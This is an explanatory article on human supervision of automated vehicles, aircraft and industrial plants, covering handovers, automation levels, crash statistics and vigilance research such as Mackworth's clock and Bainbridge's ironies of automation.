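# Human supervision of automated systems: handover, awareness and duty of care

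## What supervising an automated system involves

In human supervision of an automated system, a machine performs a task while a person, the supervising human, watches it and must step in when it fails or reaches its limits. Cars that steer themselves on motorways, airliners on autopilot and ships on automatic steering all depend on a supervising human.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering itself along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, using Ford's hands-free mode, BlueCruise. A Honda was stopped in the lane ahead. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Ford's driver was looking mostly at the console screen. Neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved, and the impact killed the man in the Honda.

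### Six steps, and what each failure leaves behind

The supervisor's task has six steps, in this order: watch, notice, understand, decide, act, and confirm that the action worked. *AC 120-71B* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airlines on cockpit procedures, notes that pilots cannot intervene until they have correctly recognised a condition that calls for it. Any step can fail after the earlier ones have gone well, and the evidence investigators find depends on which step failed.

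When a driver fails to watch the road, a driver-facing camera or a passenger's account shows that the driver was looking at a screen or phone, and the controls record no response. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total during the last five seconds.

Failing to notice something is harder to establish, because the person's eyes are pointed in the right direction. The FAA warns that pilots under time pressure may be "looking without seeing". The evidence can also be ambiguous in cars. After a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, the NTSB found that Ford's camera system did not distinguish between a driver watching the road and one looking at an object, such as a phone, in their forward line of sight.

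A person may also see the hazard but misjudge what the automation will do about it. Ford designed the cruise control in these cars not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because false detections would cause sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. A driver who didn't know about it could see a stopped car in good time and wait for the cruise control to slow down. Investigators would find that the driver had kept their eyes open, waited calmly and braked very late, and they might learn why only from an interview. Pilots have a similar problem, called mode confusion, in which the crew believes that the autopilot is doing one thing while it does another. The crew's control inputs then make sense for the situation they thought they were in.

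When a supervisor's decision fails, the supervisor has usually understood the danger but hesitated or chosen the wrong remedy. On a cockpit voice recording, for example, a pilot can be heard giving a correct warning, with no correction afterward. The FAA therefore advises airlines to decide in advance which deviations call for a response, what words the pilots should use and when one pilot should take over from the other.

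A failed action still leaves an input on the record, but the input is late, weak or violent. Moments before the Philadelphia crash, the driver of a Hyundai sedan ahead of the Ford swerved around the same stopped cars, then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. That driver had completed four of the steps and most of the fifth.

Confirmation is the step that people most easily forget. Some autopilot selections take effect only after a delay, which can hide an error. The FAA tells pilots to check the display of active modes after every change. When pilots skip this check, investigators find that the first input was sensible, but the flight path kept getting worse and the pilots made no second input to correct it.

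A record that shows no operator input is the least informative, because the operator may have failed to watch, notice, understand or decide. Only other evidence, such as gaze data, can narrow the possibilities. Broad descriptions have the same weakness. An advisory committee to the FAA cited Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as leading examples of poor monitoring, in which crews "failed to observe and respond to a critical event". This phrase covers most of the six steps, and a remedy for one step, such as a louder alarm, may not help with another.

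### Planned, requested and unannounced handovers

In a handover, control passes from the automation to the human supervisor. How much the supervisor has to do unaided depends on how the handover begins.

In a planned handover, everyone can know from the start when the driver will take over, such as before the car leaves the motorway at a certain exit. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum that writes international vehicle standards, adopted *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) for systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver's help. For a planned handover, the regulation requires the system to call the driver back early enough that the car can still stop before the exit if nobody responds.

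In a requested handover, the system detects an event during the drive and issues a takeover request, which is the signal for the human to resume control. The UNECE rules give roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck as examples. The system must issue the request as soon as it detects such an event or a failure of its own. It then keeps driving and strengthens the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system begins an automatic stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began unless the failure is severe.

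An unannounced handover follows a silent failure, which the automation neither detects nor announces. The supervising human has to discover that control has, in effect, already passed to them. A duty to warn on detection does not help, because nothing has detected the problem. Carmakers openly say that drivers of many current systems must be ready for this. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US industry's trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes a driver who is ready to take control "with or without warning". The equipment need not be broken. Cruise control that does not respond to a stationary car at 75 mph may be working as its engineers intended, but the driver still has to take over without warning.

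When there is a takeover request, researchers can time the driver's response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, starts from an international standard that measures takeover time from the request to "the start of manual driving". Researchers interpret that endpoint in two ways. Some use the moment when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others, including Liang and colleagues, use the first deliberate input, which experimenters usually take to be a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond a tenth of its travel. The later endpoint is more useful for safety, because drivers can grab the wheel by reflex before they know what to do with it.

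The time budget runs from the same request to the moment when the system stops coping or a collision would occur. With invented numbers, a car approaching roadworks might produce this sequence:

| Seconds after the request | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car signals that the driver must take over | Takeover request |
| 2 | The driver's hands return to the wheel | Physical readiness |
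| 3 | The driver brakes deliberately | End of the takeover time |
| 10 | The car reaches roadworks that it cannot handle | End of the time budget |

Takeover time here is three seconds and the time budget ten. The remaining seven are what the driver has for slowing down, finding a gap and changing lanes. Liang and colleagues would have designers plan that margin in advance and call it the takeover buffer, so that

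time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

Giving a driver more time to take over helps only up to a point, since a driver who sees no reason for a very early request may treat it as a false alarm. After a silent failure, there is no request to start timing from, so anyone who wants to know how long the driver had must first establish when the danger became visible.

### What a driver may stop doing

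SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels describe the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. For a supervising human, the practical difference between levels is which parts of the driving they may stop doing.

At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it handles both, so the driver may stop working the pedals and, with some systems, let go of the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and "constantly supervise these support features" (SAE chart, 2021). The driver therefore remains responsible for all six steps of supervision, but without the physical work that used to accompany them.

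At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may look away while the car drives itself under set conditions, but must respond to a takeover request. The driver may not sleep or climb into the back. Under the UNECE lane-keeping rules, leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the belt triggers a request, and the car must keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement. In principle, the car now does the watching and noticing, so a driver who is asked to take over has to start at the third step, understanding, with no recent view of the road.

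At Levels 4 and 5, the system never requires the person inside to take over. This applies only under limited conditions at Level 4, but everywhere at Level 5.

A system's level is a poor guide to how impressive it feels to use. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia, November 2026) describes a Mercedes system that can take a car through city streets from start to destination. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, and the driver must pay attention and keep hands on the wheel throughout. A driver's conduct doesn't change the level either. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns roles according to the system's design, so a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver.

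International vehicle rules divide responsibility in a similar way. Under the UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, the driver remains responsible for control throughout, and only systems at Level 3 and above may permit the driver to disengage. Rules for those higher levels are newer, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global regulations on fully autonomous driving systems were adopted in June 2026. The FIA, the world federation of motoring clubs, welcomed them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, with a reservation relevant to Level 3. It argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that regulators need to make the role of the "fallback user", the person who must take over, clear and consistent.

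### The cockpit and the bridge

A driver is usually a lone operator, who watches, decides and acts without help. Airliners and larger ships more often have a crew, two or more people who supervise one system together, each with defined tasks.

In a two-pilot airliner, one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The commander assigns these roles before each leg, according to *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path and, under FAA guidance, counts as engaged in flying even while the autopilot has control. The pilot monitoring follows the present and projected path, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. So when the autopilot is on, the pilot flying supervises it, and the pilot monitoring supervises both. The FAA began to favour the term "pilot monitoring"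 over the older "pilot not flying" in 2003, reasoning that it makes more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing.

Pilots hand over control aloud. One assigns the role and the other accepts it, with a short briefing on the state of the aircraft. If the pilot flying fails to answer two successive challenges about a bad approach, an airline's procedures may have the other pilot say "I have control" and break off the landing. Few car drivers get a similar briefing when they take over from an automated system.

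A ship's bridge divides the work differently. The officer of the watch is responsible for safe navigation while the master is elsewhere. The officer checks the position, follows the radar, supervises the autopilot and decides when to change course or speed. The lookout watches and listens, and reports lights, vessels and sound signals to the officer. The lookout therefore shares the first two steps with the officer, who also does the other four. International collision rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. In daylight, if conditions are safe and help is close at hand, the officer may serve as the only lookout, and is then close to a lone operator.

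### Awareness and duty of care

Situation awareness is the usual name for what a supervisor needs before deciding anything. The engineer Mica Endsley set out its standard definition in 1995, with three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For a driver at 75 mph with a stopped car 200 metres ahead, perceiving means seeing the shape in the lane. Understanding means recognising that it is stationary and that the automation is not slowing down, and anticipating means realising that about six seconds remain before impact. A driver can see the shape without understanding the situation, which is one reason why a camera trained on the eyes gives incomplete evidence of awareness.

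A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. It can apply to the person at the controls and to the organisations that design the system, train its users or set their working conditions.

### Three views of the supervising human

Some argue that a capable person in charge is the best safeguard against failures that no designer foresaw, and that this person should keep both the controls and the responsibility. Others argue that people cannot stay alert for rare failures, so a safe design must not depend on them to step in. A third group takes a middle position and accepts human supervision only under enforced conditions, such as a camera on the driver, limits on where the automation may run, adequate warning, and an automatic stop when nobody responds.

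Both sides in this dispute can accept each other's facts. The same FAA guidance describes monitoring as potentially the last line of defence against an accident and says that the human brain has difficulty with sustained vigilance. The two sides disagree about how much weight to give each fact, and much of that disagreement depends on questions that people can investigate.

It is unclear whether anyone can measure a supervisor's awareness from outside. The UNECE requires Level 2 cars to monitor drivers for physical signs of disengagement, but acknowledges that current systems cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind has wandered. It is also unclear how long a takeover needs, and whether any fixed time budget can suit both slow and quick drivers. After an accident, investigators use avoidability analysis to work out whether a person acting as specified could have prevented it in the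 time available. If such a person often could not have, the case for relying on a human is weaker, however attentive that human was. Another uncertainty is whether a second supervisor adds a real check or leads both to put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. The law has to divide the duty of care between a lone operator, a crew and the organisations behind them, sometimes before researchers have settled any of these questions.

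## The case for a human who stays in charge

In 2013, a joint group of US regulators, aviation companies and researchers completed a review of how airline crews use automation. The first finding in its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* is that pilots frequently reduce risk in flight, and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". People who want a human to stay in charge think a safe system ought to work this way.

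Aviation law gives the captain matching authority. In an emergency that leaves no time for consultation, US rules let the pilot in command take "any action that he considers necessary", even if it breaks those same rules. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), written by NASA researchers for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, cites this as official recognition that pilots produce safety. Masters of merchant ships have similar authority. Makers of partial driving automation also leave a person in charge, but that person is an ordinary driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 submission to European regulators, states that the driver "retains ultimate responsibility" when using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that handles city junctions as well as motorways.

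The case has three parts. People cope with situations that designers did not foresee, accident files leave out most of what people do well, and a named person who must answer for the outcome has reason to take care.

### Failures that no designer foresaw

On 17 January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow. British investigators called the situation unprecedented and noted that the crew kept the aircraft under control, with its wings level, until it hit the ground. In 2005, the computers of a Malaysia Airlines 777 off Western Australia used readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and its manuals gave the crew no specific guidance for the upset that followed.

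For an FAA study, *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) chose 14 accidents, including the Heathrow crash, because the crew had prevented the worst outcome. Some crews recognised that a standard checklist did not fit their situation and departed from it. Others had no checklist and worked out a solution by trial and error. Sarter and colleagues expect that pilots will still be needed to handle hidden structural defects, software faults and floods of simultaneous alarms, even with more advanced technology.

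Airlines told the PARC/CAST group that failures that no checklist covers may be growing more common, partly because manufacturers cannot test every combination of faults in tightly connected systems.

These cases show that crews can rescue aircraft from failures that nobody planned for, but not how often crews succeed, because Sarter and colleagues picked successes. The same study also compares five accidents in which both engines failed or flamed out, with different outcomes. Automation also contributed to some of the rescues. When a US Airways captain ditched an Airbus in the Hudson River in 2009, he was helped by the aircraft's automatic protection against pitching too steeply into the airflow. The case for keeping a human in charge is therefore strongest when that person works with automation.

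### The saves that nobody files

During the Second World War, analysts plotted the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that returned from missions to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) use the story to describe a similar gap in aviation, where investigators study the few flights that crash but almost nobody studies the flights that a pilot put right.

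The best-known attempt to fill the gap starts with a count of malfunctions on routine flights. Trained observers rode in cockpits, recorded defined types of event and rated how the crew handled them. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group used pooled results from 9,155 flights worldwide and reported that aircraft malfunctions "were noted to be a threat in 20% of normal flights".

Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, then scaled this figure up to the world's airline jets:

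| Quantity, 2007–2016 | Figure | How Holbrook got it |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | 244 million | Boeing's statistics |
| Accidents | 388 | Boeing's statistics |
| Accidents involving human error | 310 | 80% of 388 |
| Safe flights with a malfunction that pilots managed | 48.8 million | 20% of flights without an accident |
| Managed malfunctions per human-error accident | about 157,000 | 48.8 million divided by 310 |

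Holbrook calls this a thought experiment. The 80% is the top of a published range, and using the bottom, 70%, would raise the ratio to about 179,000. In *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, an article for the British pilots' union BALPA, Waites argues that the true rate of successful interventions is far higher, since the calculation covers only malfunctions. The PARC/CAST data give this some support. Observers recorded bad weather as a threat on almost 60% of flights, and crews completed only one flight in ten exactly as they had first entered it in the flight computer.

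The 20% figure is the weak point in this argument. The PARC/CAST group defined a threat as something that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce its safety margins, which is much less serious than an impending crash. Holbrook and colleagues restate the finding more strongly, as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", and ALPA's article strengthens it again, to interventions "to keep flights safe". Nobody estimated how many of these flights would have crashed if the pilots had done nothing.

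Still, the argument can hold even if very few malfunctions would have led to accidents without a pilot's response. If only one in 1,000 would have, pilots prevented about 48,800 accidents in ten years, compared with 310 in which human error played a part. The two numbers would be equal only if the share were about one in 157,000.

A more serious problem is that the calculation compares a pilot with an empty seat, while an engineer who wants to automate more of the work would compare a pilot with a machine that runs the same checklist. Many malfunctions have written procedures, which a machine might follow well. The strongest evidence for keeping a human comes from saves for which no procedure existed, and the 20% figure does not count those separately.

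Holbrook and colleagues also looked for individual cases in which pilots had prevented a problem. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe a specific unexpected event. The pilots said they had prepared alternative plans, listened to other aircraft on the radio and compared the time they needed with the time they had. The team then took 1,000 flights, half of which had been too fast at 1,000 feet, and used an algorithm to find the conditions that came before the excess speed. Some of the other flights showed the same warning signs but ended normally. On one of these, the pilot reset the selected speed in time, and on another the pilot slowed the descent.

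This is closer to direct evidence of a pilot saving a flight, although a flight recorder doesn't record why the pilot acted. Pilots seldom report adapting to small disturbances because they regard it as part of the job. Butler's *Embry-Riddle President Puts Forward New Approach to Resilient Performance in Aviation Safety* describes a joint project with NASA that is now using speech recognition and language models to search simulator recordings and accident files for these adaptations.

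### A person who answers for the outcome

The PARC/CAST group advised airlines to state in their policies that responsibility for the flight path "remains with the pilots at all times", whatever the automation is doing. The reasoning is that a pilot who cannot blame the autopilot has a reason to check it. Pilots and drivers, unlike a designer in an office, also share the danger with everyone else on board.

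This argument is about motive, and it has much less data behind it than the argument from saves. A motive to take care also helps only if the person believes care is needed at that moment. The driver in the San Antonio crash was responsible for the car throughout but barely looked at the road before the impact. After months without a failure, a driver has as much to lose as before but may see little reason to watch closely.

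A person responsible for a system must also know what it can do. In a 2026 letter to the US road safety regulator about Tesla's safety claims, Senator Markey's office cited a California judge's ruling that the company had marketed its Autopilot system deceptively. If a carmaker encourages drivers to expect too much of a system, holding the drivers responsible will not correct their expectations.

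### What carmakers claim about crash rates

Carmakers can count crashes directly. Teslarati (2026) reported the figures that Tesla published in February for the previous 12 months in North America, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gave more of the numbers behind them:

| Who is driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
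| Teslas with FSD engaged | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| All US drivers (Tesla's estimate) | 660,000 |

Tesla's newer figures also favour FSD. Tesla recorded no motorway collisions in 41.9 million km of driving with FSD in Europe between April and July 2026 (EVwire, 2026). Manually driven Teslas had 88 in 429.3 million km. At that rate, the FSD cars would have had about nine. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026), reports that by November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

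The comparison with all US drivers is the least informative. In the February figures, FSD does eight times better than the national average, but manually driven Teslas with active safety features already do 3.3 times better. FSD accounts for at most the remaining factor of 2.4. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises Tesla for comparing its cars with a national fleet that is on average more than 12 years old. Older cars lack many modern safety features, and their owners may differ from Tesla owners in age, income and where they drive.

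That comparison also uses two different definitions of a crash. Tesla's major collisions are broadly those severe enough to deploy airbags or other restraints. For the national figure, Tesla uses a government sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. This could make the average driver look worse, because some cars are towed even though their airbags didn't deploy. Unreported crashes have the opposite effect. US regulators estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are not reported to police.

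Road type matters because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The national data don't separate the two the way Tesla does, so the company estimated a split from its own manually driven cars. Motorhead reports that miles per collision with FSD have been falling, while the share of FSD miles driven off the motorway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Such a shift would lower that figure even if the system were no worse on either kind of road.

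Tesla's best comparison is in its European submission, which avoids several of these problems by comparing Teslas with Teslas on the same class of road. It reports that Teslas using FSD had 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven ones with active safety features on main urban roads, 50% fewer on the roads that feed them and 40% fewer on local streets. But Tesla describes these results as associations rather than proof of cause, and acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and if they tend to drive themselves in heavy rain or through awkward junctions, the manual figures will include more of the difficult miles.

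Raw crash counts are not conclusive either. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was a record, but miles driven have also grown quickly.

These crash rates also do not show that drivers are dependable, because they measure the driver and the car together. The same low rate could come from a mediocre system with an alert driver who corrects it often, or from a very good system with a driver who is barely watching. Only the first would support the case for keeping a human in charge, and the published rates do not distinguish between them.

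### From the cockpit to the driver's seat

Airline pilots have averted accidents, but this does not show that drivers will do the same. Sarter and colleagues studied only commercial airline operations, so their conclusions do not extend even to amateur pilots. Airline pilots train for failures in simulators, work in pairs and often have a checklist for what has gone wrong. Someone who buys a car with partial automation needs only an ordinary driving licence, and may have six seconds to respond when something goes wrong.

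Airline pilots also have more to do than a driver supervising a car that steers itself. Most of the habits that NASA's interviewers recorded, such as planning a diversion or judging other people's workload, are part of running a flight, and the driver has few tasks of this kind. Pilots who become passive get into trouble too. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed 26 accidents involving the systems that control an aircraft's path. In more than half, investigators had found the pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over. The group selected accidents that involved these systems, so this proportion does not apply to flying in general, but laboratory studies of monitoring suggest the same problem.

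The pilots' union ALPA, which is campaigning against plans for smaller crews, calls at least two highly trained pilots on the flight deck the greatest guarantee of safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but its position is consistent with the evidence on saves, which comes almost entirely from crews. That evidence lends little support to relying on a lone operator in a car.

Defenders of supervised driving reasonably reply that the driver and the system together only have to do better than the driver alone, so the driver does not have to match an airline captain. A person who catches some of the system's mistakes is better than nobody. Tesla adds that its cars monitor the driver's attention by tracking gaze and checking for pressure on the steering wheel. The monitoring system issues stronger and stronger warnings, and finally stops the car if the driver does not respond. Of 513 million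 lane changes with FSD engaged in North America, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after a warning from this system.

That is still about 13 million lane changes. A lack of warnings is also reassuring only to the extent that the camera is accurate. Tesla also reports that more than 90% of drivers in Europe made at least one relevant check, such as a glance at a mirror, before the car crossed the lane line. But those drivers were in the company's engineering vehicles, so we can infer little from this figure about ordinary customers.

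In the same submission, Tesla asks European regulators to let the car begin manoeuvres such as lane changes even when the monitoring system has found the driver inattentive. It argues that its lane changes are safe enough to justify this. If Tesla is right, the safety of those manoeuvres depends mainly on the car, so they are poor evidence that the driver is a dependable safeguard.

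## The case that people are poor monitors of automation

Critics of relying on a driver or pilot to monitor automation argue that people are bad at watching a reliable machine, even when they are willing to do it. Their oldest evidence comes from radar operators in the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock

British aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for hours, waiting for a blip. The operators were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. He studied the operators' working conditions and then recreated them in a laboratory.

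Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Participants therefore saw 100 to 150 steps for each double step.

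Mackworth published the results in 1948. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have reproduced it.

Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline in performance. A 30-minute break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another version, participants were told to expect a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their performance then rose sharply. In a third version, a second display showed an aircraft that was supposedly about to enter a danger zone, where participants should expect more signals, but this warning made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that interruptions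 and feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments but that urging people to be especially attentive did not. The telephone message was both an interruption and an encouragement, so its success is hard to interpret. Even so, these results cast some doubt on the expectation that drivers will stay alert because they will be held responsible for a crash, since the radar operators also had strong motives.

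The size of the effect is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. The loss in detection was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, and almost all of it occurred in the first 35 minutes or so. The loss was larger for moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference partly to tired eyes. Teichner complained that few researchers had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, which makes it difficult to say how much their detection declined.

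### Seeing less or reporting less

An observer who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from ordinary events, or may have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by also counting false alarms, which are reports of signals that never occurred. It measures an observer's sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

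where z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer begins by catching 84% of signals and raising a false alarm on 2.3% of ordinary steps. Sensitivity is then 1 − (−2) = 3. An hour later, the observer catches only 69% of signals, but false alarms have fallen to 0.6%. Sensitivity is 0.5 − (−2.5), which is still 3. The observer can tell the steps apart as well as before but now wants stronger evidence before reporting one. Had false alarms stayed at 2.3%, sensitivity would have dropped to 2.5.

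Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why observers detect fewer signals over time. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious about reporting signals, whereas Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive to them. Klein and Feltmate discuss a third possibility, that observers stop attending for a while. During these lapses they report neither signals nor false alarms, a pattern that is hard to distinguish from a mixture of greater caution and lower sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one recent study that found all three effects and two later studies, using the same method, in which only caution and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline.

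If caution is a large part of the decrement, the decrement is partly a reasonable response to experience, because people who rarely meet a signal learn not to expect one. Failures of a good driving system are far rarer than double steps on Mackworth's clock, so a driver has even less reason to expect a failure. Experiments also show that people detect signals less accurately when there are fewer of them.

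Other findings are more encouraging for drivers. People detect large, long-lasting signals more reliably than brief ones, and a stopped car is a much larger signal than the jump of a pointer. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. An experienced driver may react to brake lights similarly. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once and found little or no decline over several hours, although participants still missed signals. But when Jerison had people watch three displays, their performance declined from the first signal onward. The clock experiments therefore give good reason to expect some loss of attention, but they are not enough to predict how much a particular driver will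 lose on a particular road.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied the research on vigilance to the design of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. In these plants, a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that automating a process could make the operator's problems worse.

The first irony is that a designer who considers people unreliable, and so automates as much as possible, still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These can include the hardest tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them. The operator also has to deal with the designer's own errors.

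Operators' manual skills, including timing and touch, deteriorate without practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level by hand with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot the target in one direction and then the other. An expert who has spent months watching a computer may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. This loss of skill matters because people usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

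Knowledge fades in much the same way, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by running it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what is happening, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. A road is easier to assess than a chemical plant, but the ten seconds a driver may get under the UNECE lane-keeping rules are very short by comparison.

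Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers also often install a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

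Automation can hide a fault from the operator. If a valve begins to leak, the controller may compensate and keep the readings normal until it can no longer do so. The operator then takes over a process that is already beyond control. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's research, and parts of it go further than that research supports. A 10 percent fall in detection does not show that people are unable to monitor. The argument about leftover tasks is harder to dismiss, because it would hold even if people never got bored. Bainbridge also thought that practice could preserve some skills, and suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, training in a simulator. Operators get less practice on the job as automation becomes more reliable, so they may need more training.

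### Missing what the machine misses

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether people check a machine less when its performance is steady. They compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency, a form of overreliance.

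However, when monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They became complacent when they also had other work to do. This suggests that people can often watch a machine adequately but turn their attention elsewhere once it seems dependable. In a car with partial automation, the competing task may be using a phone. Removing the phone could help, although Mackworth's participants got worse even with nothing else to do.

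In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured what people miss when an automated aid fails to alert them. Eighty students did a simplified flying task: tracking a target with a joystick, watching gauges and marking points on a map. Half had a computer aid that told them when an event needed a response and what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to mention six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

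| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid failed to mention | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. They also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although accurate gauges were in front of them. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind faith does not explain well why they relied on it instead of checking for themselves. On average, they estimated that it alerted them to 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

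The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid would therefore be worth having unless an error made after it failed was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary error. A missed failure in a car can easily be that serious, but a commercial system should also fail on far fewer than 12% of occasions. Anyone applying the experiment to real products would need to know both how often the system fails and how serious each failure is.

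Seeing automation fail can make people more careful. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, review experiments in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. But designers cannot simply add failures to a working product to keep people alert. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often, and cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made all the decisions themselves.

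### Does more automation make recovery harder?

People who hand a task to a machine may lose track of what is happening, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people probably lost awareness mainly because they had gone from working on a problem to passively receiving answers. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

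This finding encouraged researchers to look for levels of automation between manual work and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a study of such intermediate levels, which were meant to keep the operator involved enough to recover from a failure.

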